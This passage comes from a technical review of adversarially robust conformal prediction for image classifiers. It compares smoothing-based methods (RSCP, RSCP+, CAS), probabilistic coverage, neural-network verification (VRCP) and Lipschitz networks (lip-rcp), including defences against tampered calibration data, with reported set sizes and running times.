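Robust conformal training adds smoothing and the lowered threshold to ordinary conformal training, using eight noisy copies of each training image. Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, which took about 95 minutes for CIFAR-10 on two V100 graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for ordinary conformal training. With the softmax score and uncorrected RSCP, ordinary conformal training enlarged the CIFAR-10 sets from an average of 2.1 labels to 3.5, while the robust version reduced them to 1.9.

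### The resulting set sizes

The table gives average set sizes for the softmax score. The corrected rows use N = 256 and β = 0.001, and the uncorrected rows come from attacked images.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP, no sampling correction | 2.11 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| The same with the transformation | 1.78 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| RSCP+ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+ with the transformation | 2.29 | 26.1 | 1,000 |
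| RSCP+ with transformation and robust training | 2.29 | 18.3 | not run |
| RSCP+ with transformation and Bernstein bound | 2.15 | not reported | 59.1 |

In their abstract, Yan and colleagues report improvements in set size of up to 4.36 times on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. These ratios compare the new sets with trivial ones that contain every label, so 16.9 is ImageNet's 1,000 classes divided by a set size of 59. A comparison with uncorrected RSCP using the same transformed score is more informative. The sampling correction made the sets about 30% larger on CIFAR-10, more than twice as large on CIFAR-100 and seven times as large on ImageNet.

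On ImageNet the transformed softmax score still gave trivial sets until Yan and colleagues replaced one of the two Hoeffding margins. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance V of the N scores and gives the margin

√(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

If a label scores nearly the same on every copy, V is close to zero and the margin is about 0.070 instead of 0.116. Most of the 1,000 labels are clearly wrong for any given photograph and score near zero on every copy, so their margins shrink the most. The threshold below which all such labels enter the prediction set drops from 0.36 to 0.28. The improvement applies only to step 4, because the defender has no copies of the clean image to compute a variance for step 2.

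Set size averaged 59 over the 50 random splits, with a standard deviation of 136, which Yan and colleagues attribute to trivial predictions in some runs. These figures fit one split that returned all 1,000 labels and 49 others that averaged about 40. A whole split can fail this way because the same threshold applies to every image. If an unlucky calibration set puts q slightly too low, the method stops rejecting implausible labels across the whole test set.

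On CIFAR-100, set size had a standard deviation of 15.5 with the transformation alone, which is consistent with two of the 50 splits being trivial. Adding robust training reduced the standard deviation to 1.1, so part of the drop in set size from 26.1 labels to 18.3 comes from eliminating those trivial splits. On CIFAR-10, robust training made no difference for the softmax score and slightly enlarged the APS sets, from 2.69 labels to 2.82.

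The correction also changes the best noise level. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.125 and the transformed score, uncorrected RSCP had set sizes of 1.62 labels at σ = 0.125 and 1.78 at σ = 0.25. RSCP+ with the Bernstein bound reversed the order, with 3.34 labels at σ = 0.125 and 2.15 at σ = 0.25. Halving σ doubles r/σ, which raises the cut-off for trivial sets.

### More noisy copies

Running the network more often is the surest way to shrink the margin. The next table shows RSCP+ with the transformed softmax score. Its second and third rows follow from the Hoeffding formula with β = 0.001 and r/σ = 0.5. The ImageNet sizes use the Bernstein bound, which has a somewhat lower cut-off.

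| Noisy copies N | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin b | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Highest threshold that admits every label | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Set size, CIFAR-10 | – | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| Set size, CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.6 | 12.4 | – | – |
| Set size, ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.1 | 19.7 | 10.3 | – | – |

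With 4,096 copies, the CIFAR-10 sets are almost as small as the uncorrected 1.78 labels. On ImageNet, going from 256 copies to 1,024 cuts the average set from 59 labels to 10, close to the uncorrected 8.5. The number of copies barely mattered for RSCP, which ignored the sampling error, but it largely determines whether RSCP+ sets are small enough to use.

The transformation itself adds about 10% to the time needed to compute the scores on CIFAR-10, and this extra work does not grow with the size of the network.

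### Dependence on the held-out images

The transformation's advantage does not appear to come from the 500 extra images alone. When Yan and colleagues gave plain RSCP+ the same images for calibration, its sets remained trivial. Using the extra images also preserves the coverage guarantee, because calibration and test scores are all ranked against the same separate list and so remain exchangeable with each other.

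The set-size results are less certain. Yan and colleagues kept one held-out set fixed and varied only the split between calibration and test images, so their standard deviations do not show how much the choice of held-out images matters. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) redrew the held-out, calibration and test sets 50 times. They used 1,024 noisy copies, σ = 2r, and a smaller radius r of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Plain RSCP+ again returned every label on all three datasets. With the transformation, the average set contained 8.4 of 10 labels on CIFAR-10, 26 of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 91 of 200 on TinyImageNet, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.8, ±10 and ±20.

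The sets were reasonable when the held-out sample happened to suit the calibration data, and trivial otherwise. The average set size of 8.4 on CIFAR-10 suggests that most draws produced sets of all ten labels. Jeary and colleagues trained their networks without Gaussian noise because they assumed that the defender does not know the attack radius in advance. This probably explains part of the gap between their average and the 2.29 labels of Yan and colleagues. They also left out robust training because they took the network as given. Even so, the transformation fails in a more ordinary way in their results than in the constructed example.

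### Covering most changes instead of the worst one

Ghosh and colleagues had already responded to RSCP's large sets in 2023 by asking for less. Their guarantee, probabilistically robust coverage, is

Pr[y ∈ C(x + ε)] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability runs over the image, its label and a random change ε from a chosen distribution on the ball. Under robust coverage, one harmful point in the ball is enough to count as a miss. Here, a harmful point counts only in proportion to how often the random change lands on it.

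In aPRCP, a parameter s sets how the target splits between images and changes. A share 1 − α + s of the images must pass, each under a share (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) of the changes. The earlier example, 0.95 × 0.947, has s = 0.05. At s = 0 every change must pass, which is the worst-case requirement, so in theory the best choice of s never gives larger sets than worst-case protection. In practice the algorithm draws 128 random changes per calibration image, and these are very unlikely to include the worst one.

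Random changes to an image are much milder than attacks because images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a random direction in that space is almost perpendicular to any particular harmful direction. A random change of length 0.125 typically moves the image only about 0.002 along the direction an attacker would choose, while an attack moves it the full 0.125. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski contrast this average-case guarantee with worst-case protection, and Jeary and colleagues call it a relaxed form of robust coverage.

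A second theorem of Ghosh and colleagues allows the changes to inputs to follow a different distribution in use than in calibration. If the two distributions never differ by more than d in the probability they give to any set of changes, the defender can compensate by requiring an additional share d of the changes to pass. The total share required cannot exceed 100%, so with a 90% target the method can absorb a d of at most 0.1. If the calibration distribution is spread out and an attacker always picks one particular harmful change, d is close to 1, which is too large for the method to absorb. The allowance works for random changes. When Ghosh and colleagues calibrated at a radius of 0.125 and tested at radii of 1 to 3, coverage fell, and setting d = 0.1 restored it.

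Their experiments with real attacks favour aPRCP more than the theory does. Besides the tests described earlier, they used NATTACK, which learns a distribution of harmful changes around each image. They report that only aPRCP reached the target coverage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while vanilla conformal prediction and RSCP fell short. They attribute RSCP's shortfall to its need for a special score. But the RSCP theorem covers every attack inside the radius, so the shortfall would have to come from the missing sampling correction or a difference in the set-up. The networks in these tests had also been trained on noisy images, which by itself makes attacks less effective.

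Another gap in the method is that its coverage theorem applies to exact quantiles, while the algorithm estimates them from the calibration images and the 128 perturbations sampled around each. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but they don't add a margin to the threshold to account for it.

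## Tighter bounds and tampered calibration data, 2024

### What the average leaves out

RSCP and RSCP+ use only the average of each label's scores on the noisy copies. Their certificate therefore has to allow for every network with that average, including one that scores 1 on some copies and 0 on the rest. This worst case is far too pessimistic if the actual scores stay in a narrow range. CDF-aware sets (CAS), which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the full cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy scores.

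Pick a level between 0 and 1 and consider the share of noisy copies on which the score reaches it. This share is itself the average of a function that equals 1 or 0 on each copy, so the half-space argument limits how far an attack can lower it. The average score is the sum of such shares over many small steps in the level, so a limit on each share gives a limit on the average. The defender chooses levels 0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < b_J = 1 and computes

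lower(x, y) = Σⱼ (bⱼ − bⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pⱼ) − r/σ),

where Pⱼ is the share of the clean cloud on which the score is at least bⱼ. A score between two levels counts as the lower one. The upper bound has a plus sign in front of r/σ and rounds scores up. Kumar and colleagues derived both bounds in 2020 to certify a classifier's confidence.

As an invented example, suppose a label scores 0.2 on 10% of the cloud, 0.5 on 30% and 0.8 on 60%, for an average of 0.65, and the attack has r/σ = 0.5.

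| Step in the score | Width | Share of clean cloud that clears the step | Lowest share under attack | Highest share under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.963 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.403 | 0.774 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its width and adding the results gives a range of 0.56 to 0.72 for the attacked average. The bound that uses only the average of 0.65 gives a range of 0.45 to 0.81, more than twice as wide.

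With fine enough steps, the distribution bound is never looser than the average-only bound, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is a convex function of p. The two bounds are equal only when every noisy score is 0 or 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues say their bound could directly improve Yan and colleagues' method, but the gain would probably be small because that method's transformation pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

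### Certifying the calibration images in advance

RSCP lowers the threshold by a fixed margin, which has the same effect as raising every test score to its upper bound. CAS can also use upper bounds on the test scores, accepting label y if upper(x̃, y) ≥ q, but this requires a separate bound for every label of every test image, or 1,000 per ImageNet photograph.

The defender can instead do this work once, during calibration, by computing lower(x, y) for the true label of each clean calibration image and taking the k-th smallest value as the threshold q_low. The prediction set for a new image then includes every label whose ordinary smoothed score ŝ(x̃, y) is at least q_low.

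This is valid because the clean test image, which the defender never sees, also has a lower bound for its true label. That bound is exchangeable with the calibration bounds, so it reaches q_low with probability at least 1 − α. No attack within the ball can push the smoothed score below that bound, so whenever the bound reaches q_low, the attacked score does too.

With RSCP's bound and exact averages, both routes give the same sets because the bound lowers all scores without changing their order. The distribution bound can change the order, since two images with the same average can have scores that are spread differently. On CIFAR-10, CAS gave smaller sets with calibration-time certification, while RSCP's results were similar with both routes.

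Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both versions on CIFAR-10 with 204 calibration images, 100 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Certifying during calibration lengthened calibration from 0.15 to 0.79 seconds but cut testing from 2.93 to 0.15 seconds. These times evidently exclude running the network, which would take about three million forward passes. Certifying during calibration therefore saves time computing bounds, but every new image still needs 10,000 forward passes.

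The same theorem also gives a lower limit on the coverage of smoothed sets when the defender has not lowered the threshold. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in the proof of this limit. The limit depends on the calibration data, but the proof uses a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance. Gendler and colleagues' second theorem has the same mistake, so the 84% floor in the earlier RSCP example is an estimate, not a guarantee. The mistake does not affect the robust sets of either method.

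### Splitting the error budget

The defender has only N noisy copies, so the shares Pⱼ and the smoothed test scores are estimates. CAS sets a total failure probability η for all of them and calibrates at 1 − α + η to compensate. Half of η goes to the calibration images, η/(2n) each, and the other half to the test image's K labels, η/(2K) each. The coverage proof uses only the true label's estimate, so dividing the second half among all the labels is stricter than necessary.

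Zargarbashi and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality for the calibration images, which limits the error in all of an image's shares at once. With N copies and failure probability δ, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). It is about 0.025 for 150 calibration images, η = 0.002 and 10,000 copies. They use the Bernstein inequality for the test scores, as Yan and colleagues did.

This division suits the distribution bound because the DKW margin loosens the bounds on implausible labels. Suppose a label scores zero on all 10,000 copies. If the defender certified it at test time, the DKW margin would allow for a score of 1 on about 2% of all possible noisy copies, and an attack with r/σ = 0.5 could raise that share to about 7%, giving every such label an upper bound of about 0.07. With calibration-time certification, the label gets only the Bernstein margin, about 0.002 for ten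 labels. The DKW margin applies only to the true labels of calibration images, where the distribution bound helps more because the scores tend to be more spread out.

### Binary data and the inverse ball

CAS also covers binary inputs, such as a vector that records which words a document contains. Gaussian noise suits these poorly, so the method uses sparse smoothing, which Bojchevski and colleagues developed in 2020. It flips each 0 to 1 with a small probability and each 1 to 0 with a larger one. The first probability is small because most entries are 0, and flipping them often would leave the few real words outnumbered by random ones. Instead of a radius, the threat model sets two limits: the attacker may add up to r_a ones and delete up to r_d.

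The worst case follows the same logic as the half-space. The possible noisy vectors fall into r_a + r_d + 1 regions, and within each region the attack changes the probability of every vector by the same factor. The worst function has its high values in the regions that lose the most probability.

In their experiments, Zargarbashi and colleagues flipped zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with probability 0.6. At these rates, if an attacker deletes one word, the probability that a noisy copy contains it drops from 0.4 to 0.01, and a label with a clean average of 0.9 can fall to 0.83. Adding one word raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.4, and the same label's average can fall to 0.55. Added words are more dangerous because the noise rarely produces them on its own.

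This asymmetry matters when the defender reasons back from the altered input x̃ to the clean input x. With Euclidean distance, x̃ is within r of x whenever x is within r of x̃, so the same ball works in both directions. But if an attacker has deleted three words from a document, the defender has to add three to recover it. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later formalised this as the inverse ball, the smallest set around x̃ that contains every clean input it could have come from. For binary data, it is the original ball with r_a and r_d swapped. The defender needs the inverse ball to certify at test time, but uses the original ball at calibration time because the calibration inputs start out clean.

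### Set sizes with 10,000 noisy copies

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared CAS with RSCP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Cora-ML, a citation network whose papers are to be classified by topic. For the image datasets, they used the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 for ImageNet. They extended RSCP to binary data for the comparison and averaged the results over 100 draws of the calibration set.

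Without a sampling correction, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius and coverage target on all three datasets. The advantage grew with the radius, doubling or tripling at larger radii, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. In the invented example, the gap between the two lower bounds likewise widens from 0.10 to 0.18 as r/σ rises from 0.5 to 1. CAS's coverage was also closer to its target, and it stayed above the target under a PGD attack with r = 0.125 on CIFAR-10.

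With the correction, RSCP's CIFAR-10 sets grew to nearly all ten labels at large radii, while the CAS sets stayed small on average and varied less from image to image. For ImageNet and Cora-ML, the paper gives only uncorrected results. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later ran CAS on ImageNet with the correction and 2,000 copies. It returned trivial sets at 90% coverage.

The Cora-ML results allow a meaningful comparison between the two bounds but provide little information about real attacks on graphs, because the network is trained on a graph that includes the test papers, though not their labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that a model trained this way could become perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph.

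The best noise level depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 with the correction, a smaller σ gave smaller sets at small radii, but the sets grew faster as the radius increased because r/σ rises faster when σ is small. A defender who chooses a larger σ to cover a wide radius therefore gets larger sets at small radii. CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every noise level tested, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that CAS was sensitive to a mismatch between the noise in training and the noise in use.

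### Tampering with calibration labels

All the guarantees so far assume clean calibration data. An attacker who can alter those data will try to raise the threshold so that the prediction sets exclude more true labels. Einbinder and colleagues found in 2022 that standard conformal prediction tolerates random labelling errors, but an attacker can choose the most harmful errors.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 10th smallest score. An attacker who can change two labels could pick two images whose true labels score below the threshold and relabel each with the class to which the network assigns the highest probability. The threshold then rises to what was the 12th smallest score, and coverage falls to 88%.

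The defender knows that at most m calibration labels are false, but not which ones. CAS finds the lowest threshold given by any calibration set that differs from the observed one in at most m labels. The clean set is one of these, so its threshold cannot be lower. Using the lowest threshold therefore keeps every label that clean calibration would have kept, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

Finding this threshold means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Each image has one 0-or-1 variable per possible label, and exactly one of them must equal 1. At least n − m images must keep their observed label. Further 0-or-1 variables record which scores lie below the threshold, and the solver finds the lowest threshold these constraints allow. Calibration sets are small, so a standard solver finishes within minutes.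 Label protection works with unsmoothed scores and needs neither noisy copies nor a sampling correction.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.

| Labels flipped | Coverage, vanilla, tampered data | Coverage, robust, tampered data | Coverage, robust, clean data | Average set size, robust, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
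| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

Two flipped labels cut ordinary coverage by almost four percentage points. The robust version restored it but added 0.21 labels per set on clean data. The 99-point example explains the robust figures. Nearly every image has some label with a score close to zero, so relabelling two images can lower the threshold from the 10th smallest score to the 8th. Using the 8th score gives 92% coverage on clean data and undoes the attacker's shift on tampered data.

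If ten of the 99 calibration labels could be false, the lowest possible threshold would be close to zero and the prediction sets would include almost every label. The defence keeps the sets small only while the number of false labels stays well below α(n + 1).

### Tampering with calibration images

An attacker may instead alter up to m calibration images, each within a ball of radius r, and leave the labels unchanged. Searching over all possible images is too hard, so CAS searches over scores. For each observed image, the smoothing bounds give a lower and an upper limit on the clean score. The program then looks for the lowest threshold that moving at most m scores within their limits can produce. It uses two binary variables per image, one for whether the score has changed and one for whether it lies below the threshold.

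The resulting threshold may be lower than any real set of images could produce, which enlarges the prediction sets but keeps the guarantee. As in RSCP+, the sampling correction includes a Hoeffding margin for the clean images, which the defender never sees.

Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked vanilla conformal prediction by running PGD on every calibration image and using the same program in reverse to choose which altered images to insert. Altering a few images reduced vanilla coverage slightly and altering all of them reduced it substantially, but CAS kept its coverage even then. The next table shows the tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25.

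| Radius r | Images altered | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Set size, uncorrected | Set size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| 0.12 | all | 96.3% | 97.7% | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 1.752 | 1.756 |
| 0.25 | all | 98.7% | 99.6% | 4.48 | 7.32 |

With three altered images, the radius and the correction hardly matter, because three scores can move the threshold by at most three ranks, however far they fall. The sets are slightly smaller at the larger radius, probably because the calibration draws differ, since a larger radius can only lower the threshold. The radius matters much more when the attacker can alter every image. At r = 0.25, the corrected sets then contain 7.3 of the ten labels.

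In that case, setting every score to its lower limit gives the lowest threshold, as in calibration-time certification against attacks on the test image. To resist both kinds of attack at once, the defender combines the lowered threshold with upper bounds on the test scores. Both steps enlarge the prediction sets by admitting more labels. For networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, Massena and colleagues later reduced the search for the threshold to an ordinary linear program.

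Tampering with the training data, which CAS does not protect against, can degrade the model and enlarge the prediction sets, but it cannot break the coverage guarantee, which holds for any model. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) certifies individual prediction sets against tampering with the training data, the calibration data or both. Its certificates cover attacks that add labels to a set as well as attacks that remove them.

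## Robust sets from the network's own structure, 2024–2025

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its bounds must allow for the worst function that fits the observed scores. A defender who has the network's weights can instead calculate how far that network's scores can move. This requires no noisy copies of the input, so it needs no sampling correction and carries no risk of an unlucky draw. Two groups built robust prediction sets this way, one by analysing an existing network with verification software and the other by training networks whose layers limit how fast the output can change.

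### Bounding the score with a verifier

Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), the method of Jeary and colleagues, relies on a neural network verifier. This is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns lower and upper bounds on each output for every input within that radius. Complete verifiers find the exact bounds but are far too slow for large networks. Incomplete verifiers are faster, and their bounds are valid but may be wider than necessary. The coverage guarantee holds with either kind.

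The simplest incomplete verifier passes ranges through the network layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The next layer's ranges are computed from these, and so on up to the output. The ranges soon become too wide because this arithmetic ignores the fact that neurons share inputs. If two neurons both copy the first input, their difference is always zero, but the arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

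Jeary and colleagues use CROWN, which bounds each neuron's value with linear functions of the network's inputs, so shared inputs cancel out. The remaining slack in the bounds comes from the activation functions. A ReLU neuron outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself if it is positive. If the total could have either sign, CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. Each such neuron adds slack, which builds up with depth. A slower version, α-CROWN, gives tighter bounds.

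VRCP has two variants. VRCP-I calibrates as usual and runs the verifier on each test image. It includes a label in the prediction set if the verifier's upper bound on the label's probability over the ball around the altered image x̃ is at least the threshold q. VRCP-C runs the verifier on the calibration images instead and uses the k-th smallest lower bound as the threshold, as CAS does with smoothing bounds, so each test image needs only one ordinary forward pass. VRCP-I lets the defender choose a different radius for each test image, whereas VRCP-C requires a new calibration for each radius.

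### Other norms and regression

The ball can use any norm that the verifier supports, such as ℓ1, which sums the sizes of all changes, or ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, vanilla conformal prediction's coverage fell to 87%. VRCP-I achieved 95% coverage and increased the average set size from 1.74 labels to 2.26.

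VRCP also handles regression, where the answer is a number and the prediction set is an interval. It builds on conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019. A network predicts a low and a high quantile of the answer, and the score measures how far inside these limits y lies:

s(x, y) = min(y − f_low(x), f_high(x) − y).

The score is negative if y lies outside the interval from f_low(x) to f_high(x). The vanilla prediction interval runs from f_low(x) + q to f_high(x) − q, so a negative q widens it. VRCP-I replaces f_low with its lowest value over the perturbation ball and f_high with its highest. VRCP-C uses the highest f_low and the lowest f_high when it scores the calibration examples, which lowers q.

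Jeary and colleagues tested this on simulated games in which agents move around a plane. A three-layer network predicted the total reward over the next five steps from the starting state. When an attacker could shift every input by up to 0.04, the coverage of vanilla conformal prediction fell to 75% in one game. VRCP-C covered 97% with intervals about 64% longer, and VRCP-I covered 98% with intervals about 74% longer.

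### Set sizes and running time of VRCP

The next table gives results for a 90% coverage target under a Euclidean PGD attack. The RSCP+ row uses the score transformation described earlier and 1,024 noisy copies.

| | CIFAR-10, r = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, r = 0.02 | TinyImageNet, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Coverage, vanilla | 87.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Coverage, VRCP-I | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
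| Set size, vanilla | 1.7 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Set size, RSCP+ with transformation | 8.4 | 26.4 | 90.6 |
| Set size, VRCP-I | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Set size, VRCP-C | 5.0 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.02, Jeary and colleagues plot the distribution of set sizes instead of giving averages. VRCP's distribution resembled that of vanilla conformal prediction, while RSCP+ with the transformation returned all ten labels in many splits.

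VRCP clearly outperforms RSCP+ on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the wide confidence intervals for RSCP+ include both VRCP averages. VRCP's set sizes are much more stable, varying by less than 1% on all three datasets.

PGD lowered vanilla conformal prediction's coverage on CIFAR-10 by only about two points, but VRCP-I made the sets 2.6 times as large to guard against it. Although a stronger attack might lower coverage further, much of the increase in set size probably comes from the verifier's loose bounds.

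On an NVIDIA A40 GPU, α-CROWN took about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, compared with 0.09 seconds for computing the smoothed scores. At 7.2 seconds per image, VRCP-C would need ten hours to process its 5,000 calibration images, but it would only have to do this once. For TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues switched to plain CROWN, which took 0.2 seconds per image, slightly less than smoothing took on that dataset.

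These networks are very small. The largest, for TinyImageNet, has four convolutional and two linear layers and classifies 30% of test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional and two linear layers and classifies 77% correctly. When Massena and colleagues tried CROWN on a deeper CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters, it ran out of memory. They could not apply VRCP to ImageNet.

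### Networks with a built-in speed limit

Massena and colleagues avoid the verifier by training networks that are easy to bound. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually too loose to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never stretches the distance between real inputs by nearly that much. Finding the exact constant of an existing network is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

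The alternative is to hold every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. During training, a reparametrisation keeps this matrix orthogonal or nearly so, which prevents stretching. The ImageNet network replaces ReLU with GroupSort2, an activation that sorts neuron outputs in pairs. Sorting never increases the distance between two inputs. The last layer meets the limit for each label separately, so a change of length r in the image changes each label's raw output, the logit f_y(x), by at most r.

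The constraint lengthens training, by about 10% on TinyImageNet. Afterwards the weights can be exported as ordinary ones, so a forward pass takes no longer than in an unconstrained network of the same design.

The method, lip-rcp, applies a sigmoid to each logit separately:

s(x, y) = sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where b and T are constants that the user chooses. The slope of this function is at most 1/(4T), so an attack can move the score by at most r/(4T). Massena and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which moves the logit by r before applying the sigmoid. If t is the k-th smallest true-label logit in the calibration set, the robust set is then simply

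C_r(x̃) = {y : f_y(x̃) ≥ t − r}.

This is the RSCP rule with a margin of r instead of r/σ. One forward pass gives the exact logits. As with RSCP, applying the margin at calibration time gives the same sets.

Softmax scores work less well than sigmoid scores here because each softmax score depends on all the logits. A safe bound has to assume that the attacker raises one logit by r and lowers all the others by r, which may be impossible with a single change to the image. On a 25-million-parameter Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, with r = 0.03, the softmax score gave 2.38 labels per set and the sigmoid score gave 1.72.

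On ImageNet with r = 0.02, lip-rcp returned 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS with 1,024 noisy copies returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds.

### The cost in accuracy

A network whose output cannot change sharply in response to small input changes also has trouble separating similar classes. One of Massena and colleagues' Lipschitz networks classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary VGG-19 in the original RSCP experiments reached 93%. The Lipschitz network's vanilla sets averaged 2.07 labels without any attack, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 25-million-parameter network is evidently more accurate, since even its robust sets average fewer than 2.07 labels.

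The 111 labels on ImageNet suggest that the loss is greater on hard tasks. RSCP+ with the transformation and the Bernstein bound averaged about 10 labels on ImageNet at r = 0.25, a radius more than twelve times as large. It used 1,024 noisy copies and a noise-trained network.

### An audit of vanilla sets at every radius

A user who wants small sets may prefer to keep vanilla conformal prediction and bound how much coverage an attack could remove. The original RSCP paper gave such a bound, but its proof used the calibration data twice. Massena and colleagues fix this by using a separate evaluation set of m labelled images, drawn independently from the same distribution.

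With a Lipschitz network, the audit estimates limits on coverage under attack by counting evaluation images. If an image's true label has a logit of at least t + r, no attack of radius r can push that logit below t. The share of such images estimates the lower limit, and the share whose true label has a logit of at least t − r estimates the upper limit. A binomial correction accounts for the finite number of images.

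A separate correction for every possible radius would be impossible, since there are infinitely many. But the lower limit can only fall as the radius grows. The proof therefore picks at most m − 1 radii, spaced so that the limit drops by no more than 1/m between neighbours, and divides the allowed failure probability among them. At any radius in between, the error grows by at most 1/m, which is 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 images. (The main theorem omits this term, but the proofs in the appendix include it.)

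Massena and colleagues used 5,000 evaluation images for CIFAR-10 and a total failure probability of 0.0001. With these values, if 92% of the images are safe at some radius, guaranteed coverage is a little under 90%. The user can read the whole curve of coverage against radius without choosing a radius in advance, and the result holds for any attack strategy.

The audit also works with a verifier, but on CIFAR-10 CROWN gave more pessimistic limits than the Lipschitz network did. Either way, the audit shows how far coverage could fall but does not prevent the fall.

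### Comparing the routes at small radii

Both methods need more than the ability to query a model. VRCP needs the weights, and lip-rcp usually needs a network designed and trained for the purpose. Most smoothing experiments also use specially trained networks, but the smoothing certificate works with any model.

The radii are also about a tenth of those common in smoothing experiments. A Euclidean distance of 0.02 is enough to change 26 of a CIFAR-10 image's values by one brightness level, compared with about 1,000 at the RSCP experiments' radius of 0.125. Neither group's main experiments show whether its sets would stay small at the larger radius. Massena and colleagues used r = 0.25 in a test of tampered calibration images, but with at most 50 of 4,750 images altered, which limits how far the threshold can move.

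Smoothing researchers have since reported smaller sets at small radii too. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, whose method counts votes among noisy copies, say their sets are half the size of VRCP's at r = 0.02. The VRCP table they cite gives CIFAR-10 results for r = 0.03, so the radii may not match. They also used a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images, while VRCP's four-layer network had no robustness training. Jeary and colleagues note that adversarial training would tighten VRCP's bounds.

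The models differ even more in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025). Its method needs only one noisy copy of each input and gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10 than both VRCP and lip-rcp. But it used a diffusion model to remove the noise and a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy to classify the denoised image. Its guarantee is also weaker, since it holds only on average over the random noise.

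These comparisons show that smoothing has a practical advantage, because it can use an accurate transformer far larger than the networks verifiers have handled here. Lipschitz designs also exclude standard attention layers, on which transformers depend. The comparisons do not show that smoothing gives tighter bounds for a given network.

The comparisons that favour the structural methods are also uneven. Massena and colleagues ran CAS and lip-rcp on the same 10.7-million-parameter Lipschitz network at r = 0.03. CAS returned 2.30 labels per set and took 2,615 seconds per run, while lip-rcp returned 1.89 and took 10 seconds. But the network was built for lip-rcp, and CAS used 1,024 noisy copies instead of the 10,000 in its original tests. On ImageNet, CAS used a network that had not been trained with noise.

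Both groups also set σ = 2r for the smoothing methods, which keeps r/σ at 0.5 for every radius, so smoothing gains little from a smaller radius. For RSCP+ with 1,024 copies, the prediction set then includes every label whenever the threshold is 0.20 or lower. At r = 0.03 with σ = 0.25, r/σ would be 0.12 and this cut-off would drop to 0.13, but the network would have to classify noisier inputs. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that tuning σ could improve the results for CAS.

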